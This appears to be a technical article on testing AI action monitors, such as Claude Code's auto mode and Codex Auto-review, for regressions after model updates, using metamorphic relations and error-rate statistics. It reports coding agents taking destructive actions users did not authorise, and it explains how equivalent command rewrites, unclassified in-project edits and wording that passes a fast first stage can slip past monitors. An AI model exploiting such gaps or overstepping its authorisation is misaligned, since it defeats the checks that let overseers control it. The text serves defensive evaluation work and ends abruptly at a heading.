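# Metamorphic testing of language model safety classifiers across model updates

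## Action monitors and the idea of metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. The technique dates from 1998 and was developed mainly on ordinary programs such as numerical libraries and search engines. A newer use is checking language models that decide whether another AI system may take an action.

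Many of those actions come from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It reads and edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and contacts outside services. Two prominent examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A careless command can delete a colleague's work or publish a password, so both products originally asked a person for approval before running most consequential commands.

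Users grew tired of answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of them. A setting that turns off every check removes the prompts but is unsafe in most situations. An action monitor takes over the user's role. It is a language model that reads an agent's proposed action, with some context, and returns "allow" or "block" before the action runs. It is one kind of guard model, which is a model trained or prompted to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe. Vendors sometimes replace the model behind a monitor, and after each replacement somebody has to check whether the monitor still blocks what it should.

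### One command through Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's monitor, called auto mode, came out on 24 March 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that, according to the documentation, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the reviewing.

In one of the incidents behind the design, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in the version-control program Git, and remote branches sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching their names against a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Suppose the command was `git push origin --delete old-login`.

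Ordinary software checks the action first, without using a model. Claude Code keeps a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add their own allow rules. An action that matches runs at once. If a developer had written an allow rule covering every `git push`, the branch would be deleted without any model reading the command. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one permitting anything that starts with `python`, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for running a test suite, stay in force.

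The next step exempts file edits inside the project directory from the classifier, on the reasoning that the developer can inspect them afterwards through version control. Deleting a remote branch is not such an edit, so the command goes to the classifier, as do other shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". This stage is fast, and most actions pass it and run. If the model decides to block, it receives the same prompt again with a different final instruction, which tells it to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage is meant to clear harmless actions that the first flagged too hastily. The monitor therefore blocks an action only when both stages do, and if some wording gets a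 dangerous command past the first stage, the command runs without reaching the second.

Auto mode is meant to block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent then receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block. In the launch version, three refusals in a row or twenty in a session handed control back to a person.

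Two details of the prompt matter for testing. First, most of the prompt is a fixed template, with slots for what counts as trusted infrastructure, which categories to block and which exceptions to permit. Second, the template directs the model to judge an action by its real effect rather than its surface text. The model should treat a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should judge what the script does.

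At launch, the classifier's prompt included only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because hostile instructions in a web page or file arrive through them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the prose and tool outputs worsened performance on its test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

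The input has grown since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, described giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted work. By late November, Anthropic's documentation also listed the project's standing instruction file, CLAUDE.md, among the inputs. The classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends still did not include agent prose or raw tool outputs.

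### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released its counterpart, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the local environment enforces regardless of the model's output. By default, the agent can read files, edit files within a chosen directory and run local commands, but it has no network access. Auto-review covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which a second Codex agent reads and approves or denies.

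The branch deletion needs the network, so it would produce such a request. A command that deleted uncommitted files inside the project normally would not, so it would never reach the reviewer. In auto mode, the same shell command goes to the classifier unless an allow rule covers it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and the agent continued by a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases.

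The two companies also made opposite choices about evidence. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript that typically includes the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Testers need to know what evidence a monitor receives before they write test cases, because changing the text of a file that the agent has read may change Auto-review's verdict but cannot directly affect a classifier that never receives the file.

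### Which models do the reviewing

Auto mode started on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review started on GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. It is harder to establish which model each uses in December 2026.

Anthropic's documentation only partly identifies the model that classifies actions in Claude Code. In September, *Choose a permission mode* listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier and added that a model configured on Anthropic's servers takes precedence over that default. The late-November version still lists Sonnet 5 for the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends. But many sessions now use another route, in which Anthropic's server checks the actions as part of the session's ordinary model traffic, and the page names no model for that route.

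OpenAI does not appear to have addressed this for Codex. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* that a change to the Codex source code on 16 April 2026 replaced the fixed name `gpt-5.4` in the reviewer with the label `codex-auto-review`. Vaughan took this as a sign of a smaller, specialised model. Two weeks later, OpenAI named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer model, which counts against that reading, at least for the launch. More usefully, Vaughan observes that OpenAI's servers determine which model the label refers to, so the company can swap the model without shipping a new client.

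There are signs that it did. In July, sayan-oai's *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* updated the catalogue entry for Auto-review along with the entries for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for people signed in through ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement. Aident AI's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found*, a vendor's troubleshooting guide, describes a fault that made the hidden reviewer appear in some menus as a second GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra is therefore a fair guess for late summer, but a menu label is weak evidence, and the guess does not extend to December. An organisation that relies on Auto-review may be unable to tell which model Auto-review is using.

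### The two error rates

A monitor can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The false-negative rate is the number of dangerous actions that the monitor allows, divided by the number of all dangerous actions.
- The false-positive rate is the number of harmless actions that it blocks, divided by the number of all harmless actions.

Some publications give recall, which for a monitor is the share of dangerous actions it blocks, or one minus the false-negative rate.

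The rates have separate denominators because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the monitor blocks 7 of the 10 along with 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 3/10, or 30%, and its false-positive rate is 50/9,990, or about 0.5%. It judges 99.47% of all actions correctly, but a monitor that allowed every action would judge 99.9% correctly and block none of the dangerous ones.

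Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other, and auto mode uses two stages to manage this tradeoff. The fast stage accepts many false positives so that it misses few dangerous actions. The reasoning stage removes most of those false positives but lets a few more dangerous actions through. Both companies have published figures for their monitors, measured on different sets of actions.

### The oracle problem

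Computing either rate requires knowing which actions are dangerous. In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right, such as a table of known values, a specification, a second program, or a person. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. A tester can list the right outputs for a few inputs, but new inputs don't come with labels.

Correct labels are especially hard to get for action monitors. Whether `git push origin --delete old-login` is dangerous depends on who uses the branch, what the user asked for and how the user would have taken the request, so somebody has to read the session and decide. Anthropic's collection of real overeager actions held only 52 cases at launch because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and a person to capture and label it.

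*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that the problem is general for software built on language models. The models' behaviour is so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures are so sparse, that confidence often requires testing millions of inputs, far more than annotators can label. The paper lists four properties that make testing harder: open-ended outputs, several valid answers to one input, sensitivity to context, and randomness. A monitor that can return only two words avoids open-ended outputs and largely avoids having several valid answers, but it is still subject to context sensitivity and randomness.

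T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way to test programs without an oracle in a 1998 technical report at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A tester who does not know the right output for any single input may still know how the outputs for two related inputs must be related.

The sine function shows how this works. For every angle *x*, measured in radians, sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). Take a program that is supposed to compute sines, and a tester who has no table of sines to check it against. The tester enters 0.7 and gets 0.6442. That might be right or wrong. The tester then enters π − 0.7, which is about 2.4416, and gets 0.7388. The identity requires the two outputs to agree, and they do not, so at least one is wrong. (These are the values that a program returns if it approximates sin(*x*) by *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120. The formula is accurate near zero and poor further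 out. The true sine of both inputs is 0.6442.)

The first input is the seed case, which much of the literature calls the source case. The second is the follow-up case, which a defined rewrite produces from the seed. The rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation, and a pair of outputs that breaks it is a violation. Terragni writes the general form as *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ, meaning that if the inputs stand in relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation *R*ₒ. Once a person has written the relation, a program can apply it to as many seed cases as it can generate, with no labels.

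Passing proves much less than failing, because satisfying the relation is necessary for a program to be correct but far from sufficient. For example, a program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*).

A failed test can also mislead, if the rewrite did something the tester had not intended. Terragni's group implemented 36 relations for language tasks and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of tests ended in a violation, and for individual relations the share reached as high as 80%. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine faults. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning of the original, and some pairs of outputs differed though both were acceptable. An action monitor's verdicts are easy to compare because there are only two, so when testing one, most of the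 risk of false alarms comes from the rewrite. Shell commands also have a more exact meaning than English sentences, which should reduce that risk.

### The monitor as a function

A little notation makes the relations precise. Treat the monitor as a function with four inputs:

M(request, history, action, policy) → {allow, block}

The request is what the user asked for. The history is whatever else the monitor receives from the session. In auto mode this is mainly earlier tool calls, and in Auto-review it includes tool outputs. The action is the proposed command, and the policy is the set of rules in the monitor's prompt. A metamorphic relation changes one of these four inputs, holds the rest fixed, and specifies which changes in the verdict are allowed.

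Git offers a second way to delete a remote branch. Putting a colon before the branch name has the same effect as the `--delete` option, so `git push origin --delete old-login` and `git push origin :old-login` do exactly the same thing. Let T be the rewrite that turns the first form into the second. Then for every request, history and policy, and every action *a* of the first form:

M(request, history, *a*, policy) = M(request, history, T(*a*), policy)

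This is an invariance relation, a metamorphic relation that requires the same verdict on both cases. A directional relation is looser and lets the verdict change in one direction only. There is good reason to require strict equality here. Under Anthropic's template, the model is supposed to judge effects rather than surface text, so a monitor that blocks the long form but allows the short one fails Anthropic's own standard.

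Such a violation means that one of the two verdicts is wrong. Either the deletion was dangerous and the "allow" is a false negative, or it was harmless and the "block" is a false positive. The relation cannot show which, just as the sine identity could not show which of the two outputs was wrong. A monitor that blocked every action would satisfy every invariance relation, so these tests cannot replace measuring the false positive and false negative rates.

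The notation also treats the monitor as a function, but a language model may return different outputs for the same input. A tester who sees one broken pair therefore needs to find out how often the verdict would have changed without a rewrite. When Auto-review runs read-only checks, its verdict can also depend on the state of the machine, which a careful tester will reset between the seed case and the follow-up case.

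### What counts as a model update

A model update replaces the model behind a monitor while the monitor's prompt, policy and surrounding software stay the same. M_old becomes M_new, and the four inputs keep their meaning. A flip is any difference between two verdicts under comparison, whatever its cause. A flip between versions does not show which version was right. A metamorphic relation applies within a single version, so a tester can count violations for M_old and M_new separately and compare the counts. This is close to Terragni's recommendation to rerun such tests whenever the model changes and watch the failure rate.

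An update can also change the agent rather than the monitor. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default among its Fable models in Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026). In sessions with a separate classifier, this changed which actions the monitor M reviews but not M itself. M's false-negative rate in practice could still change, because the new agent may attempt kinds of dangerous actions that M handles badly. Replaying stored cases through M would show no change.

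The separation between agent and monitor does not always hold. If an organisation's rules exclude Sonnet 5, or a provider does not offer it, Claude Code can fall back on the session's own model as the classifier. Changing the agent's model then changes the monitor's model too.

The definition also excludes changes to the software and the policy, though in practice these arrive alongside other changes. Since 6 November, when the server cannot check an action in some sessions, Claude Code asks the user or denies the action instead of falling back on its built-in classifier. Between March and November, Anthropic also extended the list of blocked actions and widened the classifier's input. A comparison of auto mode at launch with auto mode in November would measure all of these changes along with the move from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

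A tester can isolate the model change from other changes for Claude Code's own classifier requests. Recent versions have one setting that selects the classifier model (Anthropic's documentation uses Sonnet 4.6 as its example) and another that turns off the server-side route. The tester can then run the same cases twice on one version of the software, once with each model. The debug log records which model each classifier request used.

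## What a fixed scenario suite can detect

The simplest set of cases to run through both models is a fixed scenario suite, whose labelled test cases stay the same from one release to the next. Each case contains a request, a session history, a proposed action and the verdict a person considers right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite, built from core workflows and earlier failures, that runs automatically whenever the model version or the prompt changes. For a team starting out, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Tasks that a system has learned to handle can then serve as a regression suite. These should pass nearly every time, so a drop in the pass rate signals a fault.

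Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a regression that limited testing missed. In April 2026 the company added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to make the agent less wordy, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop on both models tested. The company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. This was a prompt change to a coding agent, not a model update to a monitor, but a monitor's test suite can also miss a regression if it has few or none of the cases that got worse.

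### The arithmetic of small suites

Suppose a monitor blocks all 50 dangerous actions in a test suite. If its true false-negative rate is *p*, and the cases are independent random draws from the dangerous actions it will encounter, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), which is about 5.8%. The tester can therefore rule out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A monitor that allows one dangerous action in 20 would still get a perfect score about 8% of the time.

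The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The more familiar error bar, based on the normal distribution, is unreliable here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that its width shrinks to zero at a perfect score, which would wrongly imply that 50 cases can prove the monitor infallible. For small test sets, the paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. With a flat prior, the Bayesian upper bound for 50 out of 50 is 5.7%.

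A small fixed suite can miss a regression. Suppose the new version wrongly allows 2% of the dangerous actions that the old version blocked. Each of these is a negative flip, a case that the old version judged correctly and the new version judges wrongly. A suite of 50 dangerous actions that the old version blocked will contain at least one negative flip with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. More than a third of the time, the whole suite passes and the tester misses the regression. Raising the probability of detection to 95% takes 149 cases.

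| Share of earlier catches lost | Chance that 20 cases show it | Chance that 50 cases show it | Chance that 150 cases show it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 78% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | 29 |

So small suites miss small regressions but usually catch large ones. This fits Anthropic's advice, which is based on the observation that early changes to a system tend to have large effects. The same guide adds that mature systems may need larger and harder suites.

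Real suites usually detect losses less often than the table shows. Only dangerous cases that the old version blocked can reveal this kind of loss. If half of the 50 cases are harmless, at most 25 remain, and the chance of noticing a 2% loss falls to 40%. Cases also resemble each other. A model will often get most of ten variants of one scenario right or most of them wrong, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated cases. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 50 cases are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. The chance of noticing a 2% loss is then roughly 41%, though Kaur warns that using the corrected number in this kind of formula gives only an approximation.

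Small suites can also raise false alarms. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested whether a model refused fewer harmful requests as its training went on. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points. The fall did not hold up with 50 prompts, each sampled four times, but even this larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about whether safety declined. Similarly, an update may not be the cause of a single newly failing case in a monitor's suite, because the verdict might also have changed if the old version had been run again.

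Comparing two error rates takes far more cases than putting an upper bound on one. Kaur calculates that 299 cases with no failures are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% probability takes 3,679 cases for each model. Of the eight public safety suites Kaur examined, seven had enough cases to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none had enough to detect that drop.

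### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published test results for their monitors. Anthropic gives sample sizes, so readers can calculate how uncertain each figure is.

| Monitor | Test set | Cases | Error rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |
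| Auto mode | Real internal tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | not given | 9.7% missed | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, three categories | not given | 0.7% missed | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, all categories | not given | 9.8% missed | – |
| Auto-review | MonitoringBench (hard) | not given | 3.9% missed | – |
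| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | not given | 0.9% denied | – |

The first row matters most for auto mode, because its cases come from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number". That is about 9 misses in 52, and the true rate could plausibly be half or nearly twice that. A replacement model with a true miss rate of 25% would score 17% or lower on a random sample of this size roughly one time in eight. A tester would need about 320 dangerous actions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 25%, or fewer if both versions judge the same cases.

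Anthropic also gives a miss rate of 6.6% for the first stage alone on this set. That would be 3.4 cases out of 52, so the company probably averaged several runs, and the interval for the full pipeline is only approximate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server.

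The exfiltration figure is more precise, but Anthropic generated the attempts to send data outside, so the figure may be a poor guide to attempts that look different. A later test has a similar limit. In August Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%, while paid testers who saw the same commands as permission prompts stopped only 143. The announcement does not include the number of distinct commands among the 1,053. If there were few, the result applies to a much narrower range of commands than the total suggests.

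Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for Auto-review, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate confidence intervals for its figures. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection, in which outside text carries hidden instructions to the agent, covers only running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Adding categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues judge most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. On MonitoringBench, Auto-review gets credit if it would deny at least one action in a session, which is easier than stopping each dangerous one. The 0.9% denial rate comes from requests that users had approved. It equals the false-positive rate only if all of those requests were harmless, which is doubtful given how readily people approve prompts.

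Auto mode's 17% miss rate on overeager actions can't be compared directly with Auto-review's 9.7%, because one company tested on real incidents and the other on synthetic ones. The two monitors also receive different evidence and review different parts of an agent's work.

### Gains and losses in one hardening round

A monitor can improve overall and still get cases wrong that it used to get right. The clearest published example for auto mode comes from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to.

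On this held-out set, auto mode caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and the old version misses 120 of them. The new version catches 60 of those 120 but misses about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught. Total misses fall to 78, or 7.8%, which is close to the reported 7%. An exact match is unlikely because the reported 12% and 7% also cover the attacks that Anthropic had seen. The overall improvement of 42 hides 18 negative flips. A 50-case suite with the same mix would start at about 44 catches and most likely end at 46. A tester who looked only at the total would see progress, even though there is a 59% chance that the new version misses at least one of the original 44.

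Anthropic's description leaves the size of the gains and losses somewhat uncertain. It gives neither the number of attacks nor the number of verdicts that would have changed if the old classifier had run twice, so some of the gains and losses may be random variation. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) contains no miss rates that could resolve this. The round also changed the classifier's input rather than its model, so it does not measure the effect of a model update. It does show that planning for a loss of around 2% is realistic. Apollo Research expects to repeat such campaigns when new monitor versions ship.

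### The test on 128 ambiguous scenarios

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic. The researchers wrote 128 prompts about DevOps (running and maintaining software systems), covering four kinds of task: cancelling jobs, restarting services, cleaning up stored files and cleaning up branches. Within each task, they varied how precisely the prompt named its target, how much the action could affect, and whether the target was a development or a production system. The user's goal was always clear, but the limits of what the user had authorised were not.

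The agent took 253 actions that changed something. For every prompt, the researchers had listed in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch and which it was not. A Claude Opus model then used these lists to label each action safe or unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a false-negative rate of 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

This figure combines two kinds of failure, because 93 of the 253 actions were in-project file edits, which never reach the classifier. The agents often could not find the command-line tool they expected, so they changed the system's state by editing its files directly.

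| Route | Unsafe actions | Of these, allowed | Safe actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-project edit, never classified | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Of the 115 misses, 51 were actions that never reached the classifier and 64 were wrong verdicts. If the agent took the same actions again, a better model behind the classifier could correct some of the 64 but none of the 51. Testers should count only actions that reach the classifier when checking whether a model update made the monitor worse, and use the end-to-end figure when assessing how safe the product is.

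Even the 70.3% is far above Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not see the two results as contradictory. That is reasonable, because their prompts concentrate on unclear consent, the weakness Anthropic found in most of the misses it examined. The labels look sound. When a person independently labelled 50 of the actions, six labels were in dispute, and reversing all six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. However, the environments were artificial, each prompt ran once, and the study tested only Sonnet 4.6, in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's input and its default model, so the figure may no longer describe auto mode.

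### Weaknesses that a larger suite may not fix

An overall score can hide a decline in one kind of case. *CASPER* (2026) describes how Ma and colleagues used a case study of toxicity detection to argue that testers should look for regressions in slices, groups of related cases on which a model performs about equally well. A single case is too noisy to show a regression reliably, and the whole suite is too coarse. Performance can differ widely between slices. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode wrongly blocked 9.2% of safe actions on development systems and 34.8% on production systems. But slicing leaves few cases in each group. Auto mode launched with more than twenty default block rules, so a 52-case set has fewer than three cases per rule on average. Even if the classifier passes all three cases for a rule, its failure rate on that rule could still be as high as 63%.

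A fixed suite also becomes less informative when developers repeatedly adjust the prompt to pass failed cases. After enough rounds, the suite mostly measures how well the prompt fits those cases. Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode on the same 52 overeager actions it used to report the error rate, so the published rate may be somewhat optimistic. Apollo avoided this problem by using a held-out set.

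Training data can have the same effect if a suite is public. In *GuardNet* (2026), the injection detector protectai-v2 got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen examples, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was zero. Some of that drop may reflect a change of task, since the unseen examples are harmful and harmless requests rather than injected instructions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten guard models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and gives contamination as a possible cause. Ji and colleagues publish the authorised targets for all their prompts, so a future monitor's model could in principle learn their test from its training data.

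A suite also tends to contain each action in only one form. Suppose it includes `git push origin --delete old-login`, and both the old and new versions block it. The new version might still allow the equivalent `git push origin :old-login`. The suite would pass, and adding a hundred more deletions written with `--delete` would not help. The 64% calculated earlier assumes that losses fall at random across the kinds of cases in the suite. If they all fall on a form that the suite lacks, a suite of any size has no chance of detecting them. Kaur points out that a clean result limits the failure rate only for inputs like those tested, unless there is reason to think that inputs in real use are similar.

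### What fixed suites do well

The main strength of a fixed suite is its labels, because the tester can take time over each one. A useful standard, proposed by Anthropic, is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. With trusted labels, the tester can measure false positive and false negative rates directly, and so detect a monitor that passes every invariance test by blocking everything. This is one reason to include harmless cases, even though they don't reveal missed dangers.

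A fixed suite also makes it simpler to compare results over time. If the suite had changed between March and November, a higher score might only mean that the new cases were easier. With the same cases, the tester can rule that out and look up exactly which verdicts changed. A record of those changes across several updates would show which kinds of cases have unstable verdicts.

Labelling the cases takes a lot of work, but the team only has to do it once. After that, running 50 cases through two models five times each takes only 500 classifier calls, few enough to repeat after every update. The cases can also serve as seeds for metamorphic tests. When a test finds a violation, the labels show which verdict is wrong. If the seed is labelled dangerous and the rewrite has the same effect, the "allow" verdict is the error.

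## How much model-based judges change between versions

The number of cases a suite needs depends on how much an update changes verdicts. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) was an early study of drift between versions of one service on tasks such as coding and reasoning. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) note in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* that the first studies of this kind covered only a few proprietary models.

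Since July 2026, at least five studies have looked at judges, which are language models that grade, rank or accept texts. The researchers kept the prompt and texts fixed and replaced only the model, so each experiment reproduces a model update. The texts were mostly essays, papers, chatbot answers and search results, not agents' actions.

### Origin, order and resolution

The most detailed of the five studies, Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), began as a test of the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang assembled 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already scored soundness and identified defects. Three pairs of models then scored the proposals under the same prompt: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. All six have open weights, so anyone can download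 a copy that stays the same, whereas a company can alter a hosted model without notice.

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score for a text *x* as

s(*x*) = g(w · z(*x*) + b)

Here z(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the text on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w combine those assessments into a total, b raises or lowers every total equally, and g converts the total into a score on the scale. An update can change any of these:

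- If only b changes, the origin of the scale moves. Every text becomes easier or harder to accept, but their order stays the same. Calibration, which maps old scores onto the new scale, repairs this.
- If w changes, the order changes. Some pairs of texts swap places, and no formula applied to the old scores can put that right, because two texts with the same old score may now have different new ones. The user has to rescore the texts or keep the old version.
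- If g flattens, the judge loses resolution and gives different texts the same score. Calibration is then useless, and the user should not deploy the new version.

Nobody can observe z(*x*) directly, so the diagnosis relies on symptoms, which differed greatly across the three updates. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, relative to the spread within each group.

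| Update | Shift on 48 anchor proposals | Shift on the wider pool | Separation, old → new | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | Origin |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 1.00 → 3.92 | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | Resolution |

The assumption about harshness failed, since two of the three updates made the judge more lenient on average. Gemma's mean score across the pool barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This is probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores correlated with human soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An update can therefore change many individual judgments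 because the judge has improved.

Some of the change is noise. Suppose a user selects the top 30% of proposals. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version twice, 24% to 29% of that selection changed for the two Qwen models, and 24% and 11% changed for the two Gemma models. Switching versions added about 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

A newer model might also score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The versions also differed in how much misleading text swayed them. When a sound proposal came with a defect report written about a different proposal, the older Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the newer one by 0.30. Updating a monitor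 such as Auto-review, which reads the agent's own messages, may therefore change how easily those messages influence its verdict.

### The Mistral collapse and the paraphrased prompt

On the 300-proposal pool, 93% of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores were identical. This is much stronger evidence of a fault than the 59% change that Zhang and Yang report in the top-30% selection. The 59% figure is less reliable because the old version changed 38% of its own selection when run twice. The paper's later noise analysis also implies a change of about 34% for the update, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With 86% of pairs tied, the selection also depends heavily on how the software breaks ties.

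The model still appeared to read the proposals. Its outputs were well formed and its explanations were specific to each one. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed slightly more for flawed proposals than for sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), which its predecessor had not done. The model failed when turning its assessment into a number. The same update caused no collapse on 48 code-review examples, so the failure also depended on the task.

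Zhang and Yang then reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning and ran both versions again on the 48 anchors. For the new version, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, and the share of proposals with the most common score fell from 90% to 65%. The old version's standard deviation hardly moved, from 0.94 to 0.87. (Zhang and Yang call the old version essentially unchanged. That is fair for the spread, but its most common score also went from 42% of proposals to 60%.)

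This is close to a metamorphic test finding a version-specific fault. In the notation used for monitors, the paraphrase is a rewrite T of the policy, and the invariance relation is

M(request, history, action, policy) = M(request, history, action, T(policy))

The relation should hold within each version. Here the rewrite changed the spread of the old version's scores slightly and the new version's greatly, which suggests that the update introduced a fault. Measuring the spread required no labels. A proper metamorphic test would also compare the two scores for each proposal, using several paraphrases. Zhang and Yang used only one, and they already knew about the collapse when they ran the test.

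If the researchers had paraphrased the proposals instead of the instructions, the broken version would probably have repeated its usual score and might have looked more stable than the working one.

### Large shifts in strictness

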